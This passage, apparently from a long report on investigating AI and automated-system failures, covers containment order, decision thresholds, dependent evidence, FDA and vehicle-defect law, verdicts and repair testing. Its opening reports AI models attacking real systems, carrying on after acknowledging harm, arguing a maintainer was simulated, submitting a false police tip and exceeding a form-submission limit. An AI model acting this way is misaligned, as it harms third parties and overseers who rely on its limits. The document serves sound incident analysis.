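This supports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 could acknowledge harm and carry on. It also suggests that even a blunt warning may not always work. Anthropic's blunt statement always stopped the original plan, but it came immediately before the model's next action, whereas AISI's was one section of a long summary.

AISI also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless mistakes should have pointed in both directions, so the fact that these all pointed the same way is stronger evidence of bias than the number of mistakes.

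But AISI's check is not fully independent. Its researchers shared and discussed findings with Anthropic, and they used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results. AISI was also investigating a failure in its own test environment. METR has no stake in either incident, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

### The October disclosures

Anthropic has published much less about the false murder tip and the other cases it disclosed on October 9. Its September search had found no further incidents as severe as the four break-ins. The later disclosures do not contradict that finding, because a tip that went into a spam folder falls outside that failure class. The model in that case was also supposed to visit real webpages, so a scan for unexpected internet access would have been unlikely to flag it.

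Fortune reports that some of the October cases involved federal, state and local agencies, and that Anthropic notified each of them. Fortune's description of the government forms case, "instead of stopping before submission", suggests that the model had a limit and exceeded it, while the instructions behind the police tip had no rule about forms. The two cases look alike in a log search but may have different causes, just as Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both attacked real systems but responded to different edits.

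The same edits could help separate them. Researchers could rerun each case on a copy of the website and add a rule against submitting forms, either at the start of the task or just before the form. If Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the tip, obeyed the rule in both positions, the missing instruction would be the likely cause. If it obeyed only the late one, it would share the weakness that Mythos 5 showed with reminders. Anthropic does not appear to have published such reruns. The test would need the version of Haiku 4.5 that was running on July 18, because Anthropic is already changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

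## Deciding what to do and when to close the case

A team usually has to decide whether to keep an AI system running long before investigators know why it failed. The decision depends on how much harm would come from keeping a defective system running or stopping a sound one, and the team can reverse it later. Meanwhile, investigators can start with the evidence that will disappear soonest and leave the slowest methods until last.

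### The order of work

| Step | Why it comes here | Result that justifies stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contain: pause, restrict or supervise the system | Each further day of use may bring another failure | The probability of a defect falls below the threshold for action |
| 2. Preserve the evidence | Logs, model versions and webpages soon disappear | An exact replay matches the recording, or the team has listed what is missing |
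| 3. Search records | Past cases come from real use, and looking for them harms nobody | Confirmed earlier cases of the same class, too many to be chance |
| 4. Replay | It measures the failure rate in the incident's own conditions | The failure keeps recurring, or enough clean runs rule out the rate that matters |
| 5. Vary | It needs a working replay to start from | Failures clearly outnumber those in matched controls, and the investigator knows where they end |
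| 6. Look inside, if access allows | It needs several failures to compare | Altering a representation changes the failure rate, and the representation predicts failures on new inputs |
| 7. Monitor | It takes longest to give an answer | A confirmed repeat, or enough clean exposures to support a stated rate |

The first two steps can conflict. Going back to an earlier software version contains the failure, but it may erase the version that failed. Cutting off users' access is safer because it stops the harm without changing any evidence the investigator needs.

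The order of these steps is flexible. Resampling a language model's log may take only an hour, so a team can do that while somebody else searches the records. If the system stays in use, the team should start counting failures on the first day, even though the count will take the longest to become informative.

A further step is worth taking only if it could plausibly change what the team does next. If the team stops after a step, it has settled only the question that step was meant to answer. Once Austin's cameras had revealed 19 school bus violations, nobody needed a replay to rule out a one-off, but Waymo couldn't determine what to repair from the videos alone.

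### When to act

Suppose that leaving a defect in place would cost 50 units, counted in money, injuries or whatever else matters, and that restricting the system would cost 5. If *p* is the probability of a defect, leaving the system alone has an expected cost of 50*p*. Restricting it is cheaper when

50*p* > 5, or *p* > 0.10

The threshold is the cost of the restriction divided by the loss it would prevent. If the restriction would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 5/25, or 20%. The cost and the loss have to cover the same period, normally the time until the next decision.

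This means that disagreements about the prior often don't change the decision. After one failure in 1,000 exposures, the three investigators with different priors put the chance of a defect at 27%, 79% and 98%, but all three should restrict the system. Only someone with a prior below about 0.03% should leave it running.

The same calculation shows how many clean replays are needed to lift the restriction. If the suspected defect would cause failure in 3% of replays, twenty clean replays lower the investigator's probability of a defect only from 79% to 67%. It takes 116 to bring it below 10%, so a team that plans to run twenty should know beforehand that it won't be able to lift the restriction even if all of them are clean.

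A team can act before it reaches a finding because acting requires much less evidence. A team that always acts right at the 10% threshold will restrict nine sound systems for every defective one. It breaks even at these costs, because the ten restrictions cost 50 units and the one defect would also have cost 50. But if managers treat every restriction as an admission that the product is defective, the team will start waiting for proof.

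### Findings that share a weakness

An investigator can multiply likelihood ratios only if the findings are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether there was a defect, learning one finding would not help us predict the other. Replay and perturbation search don't meet this condition when they run in the same simulator.

Suppose a driverless car brakes too late for a pedestrian at dusk. The investigator weighs the collision against the car's long record and puts the chance of a defect at 1%. The car then fails in a simulated replay, and a search in the same simulator finds many more failures at dusk. A defective car would certainly produce both findings. With an accurate simulator, a sound car would produce each only 1% of the time. But there is a 10% chance that the simulator renders dusk so badly that any car would fail in it.

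A sound car therefore fails the replay with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.109, or about 9.2. The search has the same ratio. Multiplying the two ratios gives 84, which raises the probability of a defect from 1% to 46%.

That calculation treats the bad simulator as two separate pieces of bad luck. To see the error, imagine 10,000 such investigations:

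- 100 involve a defective car, and all of them produce both findings.
- 9,900 involve a sound car. In 990 of these the simulator is bad, and they produce both findings too.
- About one of the other 8,910 produces both findings by coincidence.

So only 100 of the 1,091 investigations with both findings (9%) involve a defect. At the costs above, that narrowly favors leaving the cars running, whereas the investigator who multiplied would mistakenly restrict them.

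The correct rule multiplies the first ratio by the ratio of the second finding *given the first*:

combined ratio = 9.2 × 1.09 ≈ 10

Once the replay has failed, the search adds almost nothing. If nobody can estimate how much two findings depend on each other, counting only the stronger one is a reasonable shortcut, and here it gives nearly the right answer.

The investigator would learn far more by testing the shared weakness than by running another thousand variations. An older version of the software that has handled many real crossings at dusk could be run through the same simulated scenes. If the older version passes, the simulator is not the problem, and the same two findings now put the probability of a defect at 99%. If it fails everywhere too, the two findings are only weak evidence of a defect.

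Two clean results from a simulator whose drivers are all unusually attentive can both be wrong for the same reason, and so can two log searches that rely on the same language model to judge the results.

### Two legal standards

US law applies different tests to a single failure in a medical device and in a car. The medical device rule in force in June 2026, reproduced in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, requires a manufacturer to report a malfunction within 30 days if a recurrence would probably cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also investigate the cause of each event.

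FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), which is nonbinding guidance, states, "We presume that once the malfunction has occurred it will recur." The manufacturer therefore does not have to estimate whether the malfunction will recur, and cannot justify leaving it unreported by calling it a fluke. It can argue only that a repeat would be unlikely to hurt anyone seriously.

Once a malfunction has caused a death or serious injury, the manufacturer has to keep reporting further cases. It can stop after two years without another death or serious injury from the malfunction, or sooner if FDA accepts data showing that the chance of one is remote. Two years without harm is weak evidence for a device that doctors seldom use. If they used it 200 times, by the rule of three each use could still carry a risk of up to 1.5%. With two million uses, the upper limit would be 1.5 in a million.

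It is less clear how the rule applies to a diagnostic model. A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the label claims a model detects 90% of fractures, one missed fracture is consistent with the claim, and a manufacturer might argue that nothing malfunctioned. The hospital would then need a count of misses, or a subgroup in which the model does much worse than the label claims.

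Vehicle law starts with the number of failures. The statute, in govinfo's *§ 30102. Definitions*, says only that a defect includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material", so the courts had to supply a test. The leading case began in September 1968, when the consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported one accident caused by a broken wheel on a General Motors pickup truck. When asked about it, the company found 53 wheel failures in its records and blamed owners for overloading their trucks.

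In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as "Wheels", Judge Leventhal held that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse that the manufacturer should have foreseen, but the test excludes failures from ordinary age and wear. "Significant" means more than a trivial number, judged by the part's failure rate, the failure rate of comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. For a part built to last as long as the vehicle, the government doesn't have to show what caused the failures. The manufacturer can defend itself by proving that owners abused the part in ways nobody could have foreseen.

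The government had sworn statements about 436 failures, and its statistician projected that it could have documented 1,503, or about 1 in 540 of the 810,000 wheels. Because some of the trucks had carried very heavy loads, the court still did not declare the wheels defective, and it sent the case back for a trial on whether the overloading was foreseeable. The federal trial court in Washington later restated the test in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (D.D.C. 1987): a more than trivial number of failures caused by a defect creates a presumption, which the manufacturer may rebut, that the whole class of vehicles has the defect.

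In guidance on automated vehicles, NHTSA (2016) applied the "Wheels" test to software. The agency relies on the record of failures when the cause is unknown, but when the cause is known, it considers that a defect exists even if the software has never failed on the road. An engineer who can point to the faulty rule in the code therefore doesn't have to wait for a second crash. The number of failures matters much more for a neural network whose mechanism nobody can identify.

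A recent dispute shows how hard it can be to agree on a "significant number". Federal Register's *Supplemental Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver and Passenger Air Bag Inflators* (2024) sets out NHTSA's case against about 51 million air bag inflators, which can burst and throw metal at the people in the car. NHTSA linked the ruptures to one welding process used at every plant. According to TTNews' *NHTSA Retreats From Massive ARC Air Bag Recall*, seven inflators had ruptured on US roads and 23 in tests. Carmakers replied that designs and plants differed, and that none of the millions of inflators in some companies' cars had burst for the reason NHTSA gave. In December 2024 NHTSA held off on the recall to investigate further.

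An inflator can burst only when the air bag deploys, so seven in 51 million understates the risk per deployment. If 1 in 50 had ever deployed, the rate would be about 1 in 146,000 deployments. The carmakers' objection was about the failure class, or which inflators to count together. Counting them all together makes sense if the weld is the cause, but much less sense if each plant had its own problem.

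The two standards are easier to reconcile because they trigger different actions. A report to the FDA takes little effort, so one failure is enough. A vehicle recall can cost a great deal, so the government needs either a record of failures or a known cause. Most language model agents fall under neither rule, but their developers can still decide whether to contain a failure based on what would happen if it recurred, and whether to withdraw a product based on how often the failure has happened or why.

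Vehicle law also allows action before a defect is formally found. General Motors began sending warnings to 280,000 owners in May 1969, about 17 months before the agency ruled that the wheels were defective. Congress later let the agency order provisional notices while a manufacturer fights a case in court. Such notices may achieve little by themselves. Leventhal cites a Senate report in which 75% of owners responded to recalls when the manufacturer paid for the repair, compared with 7.6% in one case where General Motors refused to pay.

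### Three verdicts

An investigation can end in one of three verdicts. "One-off" is not one of them, because runs without a failure can only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

| Verdict | Record it needs | What reopens the case |
|---|---|---|
| Defect shown | Failure class, trigger conditions, affected versions, the repeats or the mechanism, and the controls | A failure outside the stated conditions, or any failure after the repair |
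| Unresolved | Tests done and not done, missing evidence, current probability, restrictions still in force, and a person and date for the next review | The review date, another case, or new access to logs or the model |
| Recurrence bounded below a stated rate | Failure class, version, type of use, number of exposures, recall of the search, and the upper limit with its confidence level | A second failure, a new version, a change in use, or evidence that the search missed cases |

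The bounded verdict is easy to overrate. Suppose that after the false murder tip, monitoring with 60% recall covered 300,000 visits to pages with forms and found no further invented submissions. The 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/(0.6 × 300,000), or 1 in 60,000 visits. If the model visits 20,000 such pages a week, there could still be as many as one invented submission every three weeks. Before it sees the limit, the team should decide what rate it can accept, or it will be tempted to accept whatever rate the data support.

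An unresolved case stays open, and the restriction stays in place while the probability of a defect is above the threshold. Even if nothing else has gone wrong, the case can't be filed as bounded unless someone has counted the exposures, because the bound depends on that count.

The record should also say which explanation the team accepted and what evidence would count against it, because the first explanation may need to be revised. Anthropic withdrew part of its July account of the cybersecurity incidents after six weeks. General Motors tried to prevent such a revision in October 1969, when it offered to replace the wheels on about 50,000 trucks that carried campers or other special bodies, on the understanding that the case would close for good. The agency accepted the offer but reserved the right to act again, so the case could still be extended to other trucks. After a court told it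 to keep investigating, the agency identified 98 failures on trucks without campers. In November 1970 it ordered General Motors to notify the remaining owners.

### Testing a repair

A repair that prevents the original incident may have fixed only that incident. The team therefore needs to test it on variations of the incident that were set aside before the work started and that nobody used to design the repair. These variations should differ in kind, because fifty rewordings of the same police form are almost the same test.

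Suppose a team has eight kinds of web form on which a model invents facts about people. It gives five kinds to the engineers and hides three. After the repair, it runs both versions of the model and gets these results:

| Test | Old model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, five kinds used in the design | 60 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
| Invented facts, three hidden kinds | 58 of 200 | 44 of 200 |
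| Ordinary forms completed correctly | 196 of 200 | 195 of 200 |

The first row looks like a success, but the second suggests that the model has mostly learned to handle those five kinds of form, since a drop from 58 to 44 could easily be due to chance. The third row is needed because a model that refused to fill in any form would score perfectly on the first two.

The team also has to run the hidden test on the old model, because passing it is evidence that the repair worked only if the old model failed it. Rare failures need a larger test. To show with 95% confidence that a repair has cut a 3% failure rate to below 0.3%, the team needs about 1,000 runs without a failure.

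If a repair fails a hidden test and the engineers study the results, the next attempt needs new variations, because the engineers will design it with the old ones in mind. Even if nobody studies the results, repeated attempts make it more likely that a useless repair will pass by chance. A repair that leaves the failure rate at 3% has a 22% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure, and if a team tries five such repairs, the chance that at least one passes is 71%.

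The hidden variations also have to cover the whole system that people use. Even if Waymo had tested its November update on every make of bus and every angle of approach, its cars would still have passed a school bus in January after a remote agent wrongly answered "No".
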